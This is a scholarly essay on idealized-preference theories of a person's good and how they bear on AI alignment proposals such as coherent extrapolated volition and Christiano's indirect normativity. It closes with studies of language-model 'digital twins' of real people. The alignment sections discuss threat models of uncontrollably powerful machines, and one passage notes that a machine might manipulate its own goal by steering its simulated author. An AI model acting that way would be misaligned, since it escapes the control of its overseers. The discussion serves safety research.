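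### Enoch's search for another reason

Sobel recounts the other reasons for idealizing that Enoch considered. One is that it gives the right results. Enoch grants, for the sake of argument, that it always does. But many theories could in principle match our judgments about cases, so he thinks a theory needs something more in its favour. If a theorist added information only because it improved the verdicts, the theory's match with our judgments would not be independent support for it.

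Another reason comes from ordinary deliberation. Lewis pointed out that when people are unsure whether something is good, they try to imagine it more fully, and then trust their desires more. But Enoch thinks they do this to detect the thing's value, which they assume, perhaps falsely, to be independent of anyone's desires. If so, the habit fits tracking better than grounding.

But a theorist can say that the ordinary assumption about value is confused, and propose to drop it while keeping the habit. Enoch concedes that his arguments do not damage an openly revisionary theory of this kind. Sobel says that Lewis, Brandt and Railton all offered their theories in roughly this spirit, so the concession applies to much of what Enoch criticizes.

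But it doesn't tell a revisionary theorist which changes to make. People who believe in independent values can explain why vivid imagination helps and a blow to the head doesn't. Anyone who drops that belief needs another explanation.

### The ice-cream tasting

Sobel argues that information matters because it lets people respond to what an option is really like. He imagines a careful test of which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. The organisers might clean the taster's palate between flavours, make sure the taster is equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that a trace of toothpaste doesn't spoil whichever flavour comes first. They could do this without knowing or caring which flavour will win. Nobody needs to suppose that the taster has a correct favourite independent of their likes.

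The precautions are indeed meant to track a fact that already exists, but it is a fact about what each flavour is like for this person. Sobel thinks idealization works in the same way. In another of his examples, a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would make her unhappy. In a sense she doesn't want this marriage, because she is attracted to one she has wrongly imagined. If desires determine what is good for people, it seems natural to give the most authority to desires for things as they are.

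An anonymous referee suggested a more modest reading of the tasting, on which the taster wanted a pleasant flavour all along and the test only revealed how to get one. Donald Hubin has a theory of this type. It is based on what people actually want for its own sake, and it treats disappointment as evidence that they never wanted the thing in that way. Sobel replies that Enoch can't use this theory against him, because Enoch demands that Hubin, too, explain why only some desires count. That is a good answer to Enoch, but Hubin's theory remains a rival that needs no idealized desires.

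Enoch also argued that subjective theories start with a bias towards actual desires, since Railton's demand that a person's good suit them concerns the person as they are. Sobel answered that people visiting a town ask the locals where to eat without worrying that the wishes they form on hearing the answer will be alien to them. He added that they may feel much more alienated from some of the desires they already have. Enoch replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* that the problem remained.

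Sobel seems to be right on the narrow point that Enoch's watch isn't the only model for improving a procedure. Someone can have a reason to improve the tasting even though its result doesn't estimate anything independent of the taster's likings.

### Information, intelligence, calm and character

Sobel's reason supports some changes to a person much better than others. It clearly supports giving them facts about the options, and supports vivid imagination to the extent that it shows them what an option would be like. He adds that an idealization that cannot forecast accurately loses this justification. The difficulties with first kisses and incompatible lives therefore weaken the reason for idealizing as well as the procedure.

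More intelligence helps if a person needs it to understand the options. The monk might have to be cleverer than he is to understand how a decision at thirty would affect his life at sixty. Once he understands this, more intelligence does not make his view of the garden more accurate, and it may give him new interests, such as hard mathematics.

Calming down is sometimes like cleaning the palate. A man in a rage may see an insult where there was none, and calming him corrects his view of what happened. But someone who reads about a famine in tears may understand more of it than someone who reads calmly, so Sobel's reason doesn't favour calm in general.

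It gives no direct support for changing a person's character. If the organisers replaced the taster's tongue because the taster was too fond of sugar, they would find out what someone with a different tongue likes. Making the monk more patient or more adventurous is the same kind of change. The awkward cases are those where someone must change in order to understand, as Rosati claimed about the tactless woman and her friends' embarrassment. In those cases the theorist can't get an accurate forecast without changing the person's character.

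Sobel mentions a second reason for idealizing, which is that desires formed with complete and accurate information are as rational as desires can be. He sets it aside because it doesn't fit what some leading theorists propose. Bernard Williams, for example, who held a similar view about reasons for action, required only that the person have no false beliefs. Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders have overlooked how much the roles of idealization in a subjective theory can differ. A reason for idealizing a person in one way doesn't justify every other way of idealizing them.

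### Carlsmith's tangle

*On the limits of idealized values*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), examines the choice among possible changes more fully. Carlsmith uses the name "idealizing subjectivism" for the view that something is valuable relative to a person if and only if, and because, that person would have certain attitudes towards it after some idealization procedure. The word "because" means that these attitudes ground the thing's value. Something is "valuable relative to a person" if it gives that person reasons to act. This is broader than well-being, since people can have reasons to help strangers even when doing so makes them worse off, but an ideal adviser theory needs an idealization procedure just as much.

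Two of Carlsmith's examples show that idealizing a person may take more than correcting factual errors. Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but he doesn't know that it is a robot with no feelings, and learning this would correct him. Giovanni believes that nobody may let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that people may buy such a suit instead of paying to save a distant child, and that the two cases don't differ morally. He has to give up one of these beliefs, and no fact about suits or children determines which. Carlsmith wonders whether idealizing subjectivism appeals to people partly because they mistake it for the simple kind of correction that Alfred needs.

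Carlsmith contrasts Giovanni with an imaginary robot called Clippy, whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips" in a slot reserved for its goal. Anyone could make Clippy better informed and more intelligent, then check that the goal was still in the slot. But they could also have read the goal there at the start, so they would learn nothing about Clippy's values by idealizing it. Carlsmith assumes that people have no such slot, and that their beliefs, values and habits of thought are thoroughly mixed together. If he is right, there is no clean way to keep a person's values and replace only their beliefs, as Yudkowsky proposes.

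Without a slot it is also hard to say which changes inform people and which corrupt them. Carlsmith imagines a novel, with no falsehoods or logical errors, that regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would do the same to them faces the question of whether their idealized self should read it. The novel looks like brainwashing beforehand, but afterwards they would say it had opened their eyes. One possible test is whether the method could have persuaded them of anything. The novel might pass, because it works only for egoism. Love of one's home town seems to fail, since people would have grown attached to a different town if they had been born there.

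### Who chooses the procedure?

Carlsmith considers three ways of choosing one. First, a theorist could pick a procedure without consulting the person's attitudes, and full information is the strongest candidate. But only something like a god could hold all the information. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines and can't explain why to the present Carlsmith. The present Carlsmith would rather have happy puppies. He would come to agree with the vast version if he went through the same process, but he can't infer from this whether the process would educate or corrupt him. More information also wouldn't resolve conflicts like Giovanni's if people can't learn what to want for its own sake from facts about the world.

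A theorist could instead ask which procedure the person favours now. People may have no settled view about this, or several conflicting ones. Carlsmith also asks why their opinions about procedures should outrank their other values. If someone learns that their favourite method of reflection would make them stop caring about their friends, they may reasonably conclude that the method is flawed. Some people would also choose a procedure that left them permanently ignorant.

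The remaining way is to ask what procedure the person would favour once idealized, but this is circular, like choosing a voting system by a vote under the best voting system. Requiring only that the person who comes out of a procedure approve of it is too weak, because victims of successful brainwashing would also approve. Adding checks doesn't help much. If ten copies of Carlsmith approve each step after thinking for a thousand years, he can still ask why there shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a second group to check the first.

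### One monk, two destinations

A theorist who had settled on full information and honest argument would still have to choose an order for the arguments. Railton suspected that the order might matter, and an invented example shows how.

Suppose the monk's idealized self considers two arguments. The argument from devotion is that a life goes best when someone gives it wholly to one thing, and that even asking whether another life would suit them better spoils this devotion. The argument from comparison is that a way of life is good for someone only if they have weighed it against others, and that untested devotion is only habit. The monk will accept either argument unless he has already accepted the other. After accepting the first, he regards comparing lives as a temptation, and after accepting the second, he regards his former devotion as a lack of imagination.

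| Order | After the first argument | After the second argument |
|---|---|---|
| Devotion, then comparison | Thinks comparing lives spoils them | Rejects comparison and stays in the monastery |
| Comparison, then devotion | Thinks untested devotion is habit | Rejects devotion and leaves for the garden |

At the end, both versions of the monk have heard the same two arguments and know the same facts about gardens and monasteries. More time won't make them agree, because each will keep rejecting the argument he has already rejected. Each is also content with the order in which he heard the arguments.

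Restating an argument can change the result of a vote across all the possible orders, even though such a vote looks fairer. With two arguments there are two orders, and the vote is tied. If a third argument only uses a different example to restate the argument from comparison, and affects the monk in the same way, there are six orders. Devotion comes first in two of them, so the monk stays in two and leaves in four. Leaving now wins by two to one, although nobody has given the monk a new reason to leave.

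A theorist could have the monk hear both arguments before he accepts either. This would remove some arbitrary effects of the order in which he hears them, but it isn't neutral. He would have to step back from his devotion to compare it with something else, and whether he should do that is the point in dispute between the two arguments.

At least one of the two versions is mistaken if the verdict only tracks the monk's good. But if the verdict grounds his good, neither version is mistaken, and the theory gives no answer until someone specifies an order. The example proves only that order could matter. For many changes of belief it makes no difference, as when the drinker refuses the bleach whether they learn about it before or after they learn the date. Carlsmith treats the extent of order dependence as an empirical question, and in a comment under his essay he guesses that individual people's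 reflection is fairly sensitive to where it starts. He points out that in ordinary life someone can meet a partner who loves the Stoics, move to another state with her, and pick up a whole set of opinions.

### Choosing which results to trust

Defenders of idealization can hope that most reasonable procedures lead to similar results, or accept some vagueness where they don't. Carlsmith takes both replies seriously. He doubts that any plausible idealized version of himself would want to eat bricks or torture cats, so he can call those things mistakes even if his idealized selves disagree about much else.

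Where they do disagree, he thinks people must partly decide for themselves which results to treat as authoritative, and how much authority to give them. A friend was distressed that his own idealized self might be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith answers that the friend can refuse to follow such a self, even if every procedure led to it. What someone would become under certain conditions is one more fact about them, and they still have to choose how to respond to it.

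This avoids the circle, but it weakens one of the theory's main attractions, which was that people can be wrong about what to value. On Carlsmith's view, the monk could dismiss every adviser who recommends the garden without making a mistake, unless leaving would serve something he already values. Carlsmith admits that he has no worked-out account of how such a choice differs from an arbitrary one, but he expects that it does, since people who choose this way are not indifferent between the options.

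A commenter on the essay replied that "good is what an idealized version of me would judge good" fails as a definition but is still a useful heuristic. The commenter thought it helps most when people are too busy with emergencies or competition to work out what is good, but can describe a version of themselves without those pressures. They could then proceed in "little baby steps", with each version approving the next. The commenter added that even the simplest steps involve value judgments, and that the method quickly becomes less useful after fixing the most urgent problems. Carlsmith agreed that the heuristic was useful and that small steps were a reasonable way to apply it.

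Small steps would probably have kept Carlsmith away from the creature with the galaxy-sized brain, or at least given him many chances to stop. They would not have brought the two monks back into agreement, since each approved of every step he took. The early steps are the safest ones to share, since both monks would have agreed to get a night's sleep and to learn what gardeners' work involves.

Anyone who runs a reasonable procedure on the monk's behalf therefore also has to choose which of the two arguments to present first. If they use a program that imitates him, a single run would return a confident answer with no sign that reversing the order leads to the opposite answer. If Carlsmith is right, the monk should choose the order himself, and a designer who fixes it in advance has made that choice for him.

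## Idealized people as specifications for machines, 2004 to 2021

The designer of a machine more powerful than any government might decide for everyone, while a designer who fixes the order of the monk's reflection decides only for him. Yudkowsky was working on the problem of designing such a machine by 2004, and Muehlhauser and Helm later explained the fear behind it. Many researchers had argued that a machine able to improve itself could become too powerful for people to stop. If its goals differed from people's goals, it could destroy what they value.

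*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) asks what goal anyone could safely give such a machine. Yudkowsky doubts that programmers could write one down directly. A machine trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. A list of ten well-chosen moral principles would not be much safer, because human psychology contains hundreds of drives and the machine would ignore any that the list left out. For example, it might keep people from harm by taking away their liberty.

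The programmers' principles might also be wrong. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an online Arbital article about a later version of the proposal, gives the hypothetical example of ancient Greeks telling such a machine to maximize glorious deaths in battle. Tarleton (2010), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, describes Yudkowsky's alternative as building a system that discovers what goals people would want on reflection, instead of programming in a moral theory.

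### What the machine would extrapolate

Yudkowsky explains the idea with the example of a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. The diamond is in box B, but Fred guesses that it is in box A and decides to take A. His volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was.

Yudkowsky would have the machine give its model of Fred more time to think as well as more knowledge. Fred may be planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, when another week's thought would show him a simpler way that he would prefer.

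The machine would also make the model more like the person Fred wishes he were. Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve and says his reason is to protect other people. The machine examines Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and has made up that reason. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred, he would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky would not count Steve's murder as part of Fred's volition.

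This changes Fred's character, which Railton did not intend his idealization to do. But Fred's own ideals determine the change, so Yudkowsky can answer theorists who ask which traits an improved person should have. That answer works less well for someone like Rosati's tactless woman, who may not want to be different.

Finally, the machine would model people growing up together. Yudkowsky didn't want it to predict what Fred would become "alone in a padded cell", because people influence one another and sometimes make one another kinder.

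He describes three ways the result might be unreliable. Spread is unpredictability, as when Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow and nobody can predict it more precisely. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred would reject the banana if he got it and complain if he didn't. Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the volition to Fred as he is now. Fred would agree at once that he wants box B, but a very distant volition might be incomprehensible to him.

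Yudkowsky thought that in ordinary life people should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because people predict too badly and are too fond of interfering with others for their own good. By this rule, an abbot who thought the monk would be happier in a garden could tell him so, but would have to drop the matter if the monk still disagreed after hearing his argument. Yudkowsky thought a vastly more capable machine called for different precautions, but any adviser that people could build today seems much closer in ability to the abbot than to such a machine.

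### What coherence adds

The machine would extrapolate everyone's volition, then act only where the results agreed strongly enough. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone, once extrapolated, might object to being turned into paperclips but still disagree about pizza toppings. The machine should then prevent people from being turned into paperclips but not intervene in their choice of toppings.

Coherence depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. Yudkowsky says that a strong and clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%. He also wanted the machine to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's unimaginably distant future selves will prize cheesecake, for reasons nobody can now understand. That would be a good reason to stop anyone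 from destroying all cheesecake, but not to fill people's lives with it. If people's volitions were too chaotic to extrapolate, the machine should ask a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess.

This deals with disagreement more modestly than a theory of value can, because Firth's theory has to account for every act on which ideal observers disagree, while Yudkowsky's machine can leave the matter to people. But the machine will do little if people agree about little, and the essay gives no evidence about how much their extrapolated volitions would agree. Arbital calls it suspicious if a procedure finds no agreement even about being turned into paperclips, and suggests that its designers have probably construed volition in a silly way. That is sensible for paperclips, but applied more widely it would let designers keep adjusting the procedure until they liked the answer, and Arbital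 also warns against trying a dozen definitions.

Yudkowsky meant the procedure only as a starting point, or "initial dynamic". It would first work out what people would want to run in its place, which might be an improved procedure or something different. He thought that extrapolating each person separately would be a reasonable end point, but a bad way to begin because the programmers would have to decide permanently how the separate volitions interact and who counts as an individual. An infant's volition, extrapolated alone, might not include growing into a human adult.

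Yudkowsky also uses the initial dynamic to respond to the circle that Carlsmith later described. He agrees that nobody can start from nothing, but hopes that a satisfactory first procedure could find a better one. He accepts that different first procedures might lead to different final ones, each the best by its own standard, and would not mind as long as each led to what he calls a "Nice Place to Live". This is reasonable as engineering, but it relies on a judgment from outside the procedure about which outcomes are nice.

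He considered having a person, the Last Judge, look at the predicted future before the machine acted and answer only yes or no. But someone from 1800 who saw the America of 2000 might have been glad that slavery was gone and still have said no because of interracial marriage. A check by people as they are can catch a disastrous error, but it can also block the moral progress that the extrapolation was supposed to predict.

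Part of the proposal's appeal was political, since people with different moral views might accept the same procedure without accepting each other's conclusions. Arbital gives the analogy of two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Neither would let the other program a figure into a machine, but both might agree to let the machine weigh the evidence, especially before either knows the answer.

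### Separating values from beliefs

In the 2004 essay, the machine would start from a readout of a person's brain or an approximate model of their mind, and then do "something complicated". Yudkowsky gave more detail in his comment on the post by Muehlhauser and crazy88, where he compared the problem to writing a chess program. Telling the program to make wise and well-informed moves is useless. But once programmers have defined a winning position, the program can search for moves that lead to one, and can approximate the search when a full one would take too long. He wanted a definition of helping people that a program could approximate in the same way.

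In his candidate procedure, the machine keeps the person's values, corrects their beliefs and runs the model again, so the model of the bleach drinker refuses the glass. Separating the values from the beliefs is the most doubtful step. Carlsmith worried that human minds may not divide into values and beliefs. Even if they do, a person's choices may not show which is which. For example, three different accounts of Fred's values and beliefs all predict that he will take box A.

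| Account of Fred | What he believes | Choice now | Choice once he has true beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the diamond and chooses sensibly | It is in A | A | B |
| Wants to avoid the diamond and chooses sensibly | It is in B | A | A |
| Wants the diamond but always picks the box he thinks is wrong | It is in B | A | A |

If the machine opened both boxes in front of Fred, it could tell whether he was the ordinary diamond-seeker. But it could never distinguish the man who avoids diamonds from the man who wants them and always defeats himself, because they choose alike in every situation. To help them, it would have to give the first man A and the second man B.

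Nobody is that self-defeating, and a machine could reasonably be built to assume so. But many people smoke every day and say they want to stop. A model could predict each cigarette perfectly by assuming either that they value smoking or that they value stopping and are weak-willed. What they say is further evidence, though some may say it only to please their doctors. The machine needs an assumption about how people go wrong, and better prediction doesn't supply one.

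People's values may also be inconsistent. In Arbital's example, someone prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No scoring of the toppings can match all three preferences, because the score for onions would have to be higher than itself. A helper could offer all three toppings at once and see which the person picks, or explain the inconsistency and ask what they want done about it. These methods might give different answers. Yudkowsky acknowledges in his comment that a predictively accurate model of a person would be messy, and that getting consistent advice from it would take more than correcting beliefs. The later Arbital article describes even "know more" as value-laden, and advises against trying the whole scheme on a first very powerful machine.

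### The parliament of simulated selves

The machine might have to work out what each person would want before it could work out what humanity would want. Muehlhauser and crazy88 call this first step Personal CEV, after Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). They note that it closely resembles an ideal adviser theory, so they ask whether Sobel's objections apply to it.

They suggest a design that borrows from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had proposed an imaginary parliament for people unsure which moral theory is true. The machine would simulate many versions of one person, starting from different times in that person's life and developing along different paths. Some of these versions would then form a parliament, where they would vote and trade votes.

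Sobel's objection about too many voices was that a person's informed selves may disagree. The parliament avoids this objection in the sense that it gives them a way to reach a decision. But its voting rules then determine how much one self's concerns count against another's. Muehlhauser and crazy88 can accept this because they want only a technique for learning about someone's good, not a definition of it. They say they would consider themselves better informed about their values if they knew how their own parliaments had voted. That seems right, much as a person learns something from a divided panel of doctors, though they would learn more from the parliaments' speeches than from the votes.

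His second objection was that an adviser who lives many lives with amnesia and then remembers them all may see them from a distorted perspective. No member of the parliament has to do this, because each has led only one life. But this also means that no member can compare its life with all the others. If Sobel is right that people must live some lives to judge them, the gardener in the monk's parliament will vote on monasteries without knowing what forty years in one would have been like. Muehlhauser and crazy88 concede that such members may overvalue or undervalue parts of their own lives. They think this problem might defeat a definition of value, but that a technique could still work if the members collectively knew enough.

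The parliament also avoids the objection that recovering so many memories would drive the adviser mad, since nobody recovers any. But living some of the lives might also drive the person mad. Muehlhauser and crazy88 warn that if most of a person's possible lives would do so, choosing members at random could produce "a vote by the mad".

Sobel's remaining objection is that an adviser used to perfection might think the actual person better off dead. This objection still applies, because a majority of advisers could give that advice as easily as one could. An adviser able to improve itself that far might recommend improving the monk instead of ending his life, but this could turn him into someone he wouldn't recognize.

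Choosing the members is probably the hardest part of the design. Excluding the mad requires a standard of sanity, and a strict enough standard would exclude anyone who had joined a monastery at the age of six. Even with a fair standard, the result depends on how many members represent each way of life. If a designer simulates four versions of the monk who garden, growing roses, vegetables, apples and vines, and only one who prays, the group starts with a four-to-one majority for gardening.

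Under some rules, a single hostile member of a parliament can do great damage. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with showing this for a parliament that represents a whole population. The same problem can arise when the members are the selves of one person. Suppose that 99 of the monk's 100 selves want him to have a good life, which they value at 1. The other self has come to hate what he was and would make him suffer, which the 99 value at −100. If the selves fail to agree, the rules pick one at random to decide. The expected value for the 99 is then (0.99 × 1) + (0.01 × −100) = −0.01. They would do better to accept any deal they valued above −0.01, even one that left the monk with a life they valued at 0.

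A parliament could use another rule for deadlock, such as leaving the monk where he is, but that would favour the monastery. The designer also needs reasonably accurate simulations, and the simulated people might have moral claims of their own.

### A goal defined by a calculation nobody performs

Yudkowsky's dynamic and the parliament are both procedures that a machine would have to carry out, at least approximately. The computer scientist Christiano (2012) took a different approach in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. "Indirect normativity" is Bostrom's term for specifying values by describing how to find them instead of listing them.

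*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* explains the construction. Christiano defines a mathematical model of one human brain, then specifies an imaginary environment in which that brain spends centuries thinking about what is good, with enormous computing power to help. At the end, the simulated person writes down a utility function, a rule that scores possible outcomes. The machine's goal is to maximize the score, whatever the rule turns out to be.

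No computer has to run those centuries of thought. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares the definition to "the number of primes less than 2^(2^100)". Nobody could count these primes, but the phrase picks out exactly one number, and we know that it is less than half of 2^(2^100) because 2 is the only even prime. Similarly, a machine might be confident that the simulated person would not ask it to kill everyone, without knowing what they would ask for.

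Nobody has to carry out the calculation, so the definition can give the idealized person a thousand years to think and more computing power than the universe could supply. The definition also stays the same as the machine's predictions improve, so programmers don't have to replace the goal when they build a faster computer. If the machine can estimate the result by abstract reasoning, it may never need to create a detailed simulated person.

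Precision also removes the ambiguity in the theory of the two monks. Specifying that the simulated monk hears the argument from devotion first settles where he ends up. But Christiano's method fixes these starting conditions without showing that they are the right ones, which a theory of the monk's good would have to do. Christiano's aim was lower. He did not think the proposal adequately solved the problem of controlling AI, but to his knowledge it was the first precisely specified goal to pass a "not terrible" bar, meaning that pursuing it without restrictions would not obviously have terrible consequences.

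Even this is hard to establish. The comparison with primes makes the proposal look better supported than it is, because mathematicians have proved theorems about primes, but nobody has proved any about what people conclude after centuries of thought. The simulated person might go mad, or come to care about things that would have appalled them at the start. Yudkowsky's padded cell fairly describes some versions of the arrangement, though a person with unlimited computing power could perhaps simulate some company.

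The machine might also influence its own goal. If the simulated person tries to predict the machine's behavior, the machine may have a reason to be predictable in ways that lead the person to write a goal that is easy to achieve. The person could avoid this by not reasoning about the machine until they understood the danger.

Christiano later worried that a machine able to gain power might still be unable to reason about such an abstract definition, and that the definition's imaginary author was too unlike any real person to trust. He came to prefer a definition that relies on people much like those alive now. These people live in the real world under their machines' protection and can leave harder judgments to people who come a little later. This resembles the small steps that Carlsmith endorsed in 2021. The result is also easier to predict, because it depends on how fairly ordinary people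 would judge their own futures.

### A moral adviser with its user's principles

In *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2018), the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu describe a more everyday machine, a program that would help people make moral decisions by gathering and processing far more information than they could themselves. It would take its moral principles from the user and advise the user how to act on them.

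They present the program as a version of Firth's ideal observer. It would be disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. In the dam case, it could tell a councillor about the town's leaking pipes, or point out that she had opposed a similar scheme when it threatened her own street.

But unlike Firth, it would not be absolutist. Suppose one councillor believes that nobody may take a family's land without the family's consent, and another believes in doing whatever helps the most people. Two copies of the program could agree on every fact about the valley and still give the councillors opposite advice, without either making a mistake.

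The difference comes from the last item on Firth's list, the normality that gives his observer a reaction to the facts. Giubilini and Savulescu's program has no reaction of its own, so the user's principles replace normal feeling. This avoids Brandt's objection that ideal observers might disagree, but only because the program's verdicts are no longer meant to hold for everyone, which means they cannot define rightness in Firth's sense. The program has the ideal observer's knowledge and fairness without its authority. In that respect it is closer to an ideal adviser, although it advises on the user's morality rather than their well-being.

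The program is also a rather deferential adviser, since it starts from the principles its user gives it, whereas Railton's A+ may tell people to want different things. Giubilini and Savulescu see this as a merit because it respects the user's autonomy. They expect the program to help people reach reflective equilibrium, a state in which their principles and their judgments about particular cases fit together. It could show Carlsmith's Giovanni that his beliefs about drowning children and expensive suits conflict, but not which to give up, unless he had a further principle that decided the matter. If a user's principles were cruel but consistent, the program would give consistent, well-informed advice on how to act cruelly, unless its designers added limits of their own.

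The program lets users state their own principles, so it seems to need less knowledge of them than the other proposals do, but few people could state their principles fully. A councillor who tells it that she values both property and the public good has not said how many households without water would justify flooding one farm. The program must keep asking her about such cases or predict her answers, and to predict them it needs a model of her.

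The other three proposals need a much better model of a person. Yudkowsky assumed a brain readout or an approximate model of a mind, Muehlhauser and crazy88 assumed reasonably accurate simulations, and Christiano's definition begins with a mathematical model of someone's brain. None of them had such a model, and each proposal would use it to predict thoughts that the person has never had. Errors that hardly matter in predicting someone's next decision could matter a great deal in predicting those thoughts. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of getting each step of someone's reflection right and never recovers from a mistake. It would get through ten steps without error about 90% of the time, but through a hundred only about 37%.

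## How well language models imitate actual people, 2022 to 2026

The 99% in that calculation was an assumption, because nobody has measured how often a program gets a step of someone's reflection right. Researchers have measured how well language models predict particular people's answers in surveys and experiments, which is easier to measure. A program that can't predict the monk's answers now would be a poor guide to what he might come to think.

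### How to make a digital twin

The usual method is prompting. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes the common version, in which the model receives a person's answers to a long questionnaire and predicts their answers to questions left out of the record. The model can draw inferences from what the person said in a questionnaire or interview, but if nobody asked the monk about physical work, it has to guess from the rest of the record.

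Someone who has kept thousands of letters or emails may have too much text for one prompt. A retrieval system searches the archive for passages related to each new question and adds only those to the prompt. This can reproduce the person's exact opinions in their own words, even on obscure subjects, but only if the archive contains something relevant.

Fine-tuning on a person's writing, as with DigiDan, can carry over habits of style and argument that no single passage shows. But a model can learn to sound like someone without learning to judge as they would. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models given text from particular people could predict how those people would answer a personality questionnaire. Many of the predictions were close to what the models would have predicted for anyone, which suggests that they made little use of the text. GPT-4 did best, but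 only on some traits.

### From simulated groups to interviewed people

Early work simulated groups. In a study from 2022 and 2023, Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, short demographic descriptions of people and collected its answers, which they called "silicon samples". *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reports that Argyle's group found the model could reproduce how answers were distributed within demographic groups. A model can do that and still be wrong about individual members. For example, it may correctly predict that 60 out of 100 farmers will back a candidate but be wrong about which farmers many of them are.

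Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, tried to predict individuals. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, asking for their life stories and views on current issues. The researchers put each person's whole transcript, averaging about 6,500 words, into a prompt for GPT-4o and told the model to imitate that person.

The participants and their simulations answered the same 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. They also completed a personality questionnaire, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later the participants repeated all of it. The simulations' normalized accuracy on the survey was 0.85, compared with 0.71 for simulations based only on a person's age, gender, race and political ideology.

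### What a score of 0.85 hides

Normalized accuracy is the share of a person's answers that the twin matches, divided by the share that the person repeats when asked again. If someone repeats 80% of their answers after two weeks and the twin matches 68%, the score is 68/80 = 0.85. Dividing accounts for people's inconsistency, since it seems unfair to expect a twin to match a person's answers more often than the person does.

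The figure "85% accurate" may mislead readers, because this twin got 32 of every 100 answers wrong. The score also includes answers that anyone could have guessed. Suppose the person gave the most popular answer to 60 of the 100 questions. A program that always chose the most popular answer, using no information about the person, would score 60/80 = 0.75. The twin matched only 8 more answers than that program would, while the person's own repeated answers matched 20 more.

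These invented numbers are close to the real ones. In a revised version of their paper, Park and colleagues report that choosing the most common answer for everybody matches 59.3% of answers, while people match 79.5% of their own when asked again. A program with no information about anyone would therefore score about 0.75 (59.3/79.5).

The problem is worse in another dataset, Twin-2K-500, for which Olivier Toubia and colleagues asked 2,058 Americans more than 500 questions. They reported that simulated twins of these people, built with GPT-4.1-mini, were about 88% as accurate at predicting their answers as the people themselves were at repeating them. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the test, the twins scored 89.0% on this measure, but predicting the average answer for everyone scored 92.6%.

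Even a high score that beat this baseline would measure only part of what it takes to imitate someone. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the 0.85 figure concerns recorded answers to questionnaires and tasks. Nobody asked the participants' friends or spouses whether they would recognise the simulation, or followed the participants for years.

### The funhouse mirrors

Toubia then joined a larger group to test the same kind of twin on questions that were not in the earlier surveys. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), since published in *Science Advances*, 1,784 people from the Twin-2K-500 panel took part in 19 new studies with a total of 164 outcomes, on topics ranging from hiring by algorithm to sharing misinformation. Each twin was GPT-4.1 prompted with one person's earlier answers.

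The researchers measured accuracy by the gap between a twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 is off by one step out of six, so its accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.833. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins'. A correlation near 1 means that people who gave higher answers had twins that did too, and a correlation of 0 means that the twins' answers don't help predict who answered higher.

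| What the model received | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The person's full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Giving the twin hundreds of answers about a person's character, abilities and preferences did not make it more accurate, by a statistically significant margin, than giving it 14 facts such as age, income and party. The full record did improve the correlation, but a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people.

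The correlation can rise even when accuracy doesn't. Peng and colleagues imagine two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. From demographics alone, the model might answer 3 for both. With full records, it might answer 3 and 5. It is still one point off each time, but it now puts the two people in the right order.

The study describes five distortions:

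- The twins are too alike. Their answers varied less than people's answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and a full-record twin was on average closer to a model with no personal information than to its own human.
- They stereotype. Their answers were closer still to those of twins built from demographics alone.
- They fit some groups better than others. Accuracy was higher for people with more education and income, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. (The monk, who prays in church several times a day, isn't among them.)
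- Their opinions lean in certain directions, towards trust in other people, for example, and towards comfort with technology, perhaps because of how developers trained the underlying model.
- They are too knowledgeable and too rational. They knew about market fees and surcharges that their humans did not, and they failed to show some common irrationalities of choice.

The last distortion had an exception. Many people stick with whichever option someone has preselected for them. The twins did not show this tendency in a newly designed experiment, but they showed it strongly in a classic one. The model's training data probably included descriptions of the classic result, which the model then reproduced.

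Peng and colleagues suggest that twins may be more promising as "well-informed advisors" than as copies. Such a twin seems closer to A+, who also knows more than A and makes fewer mistakes, but A+ has to start from A's own concerns. These twins differed from their humans in their opinions as well as their knowledge. For example, a twin of the monk might be both cleverer and more comfortable with technology, when the monk asked for at most one of those changes.

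### Averages, people and particular judgments

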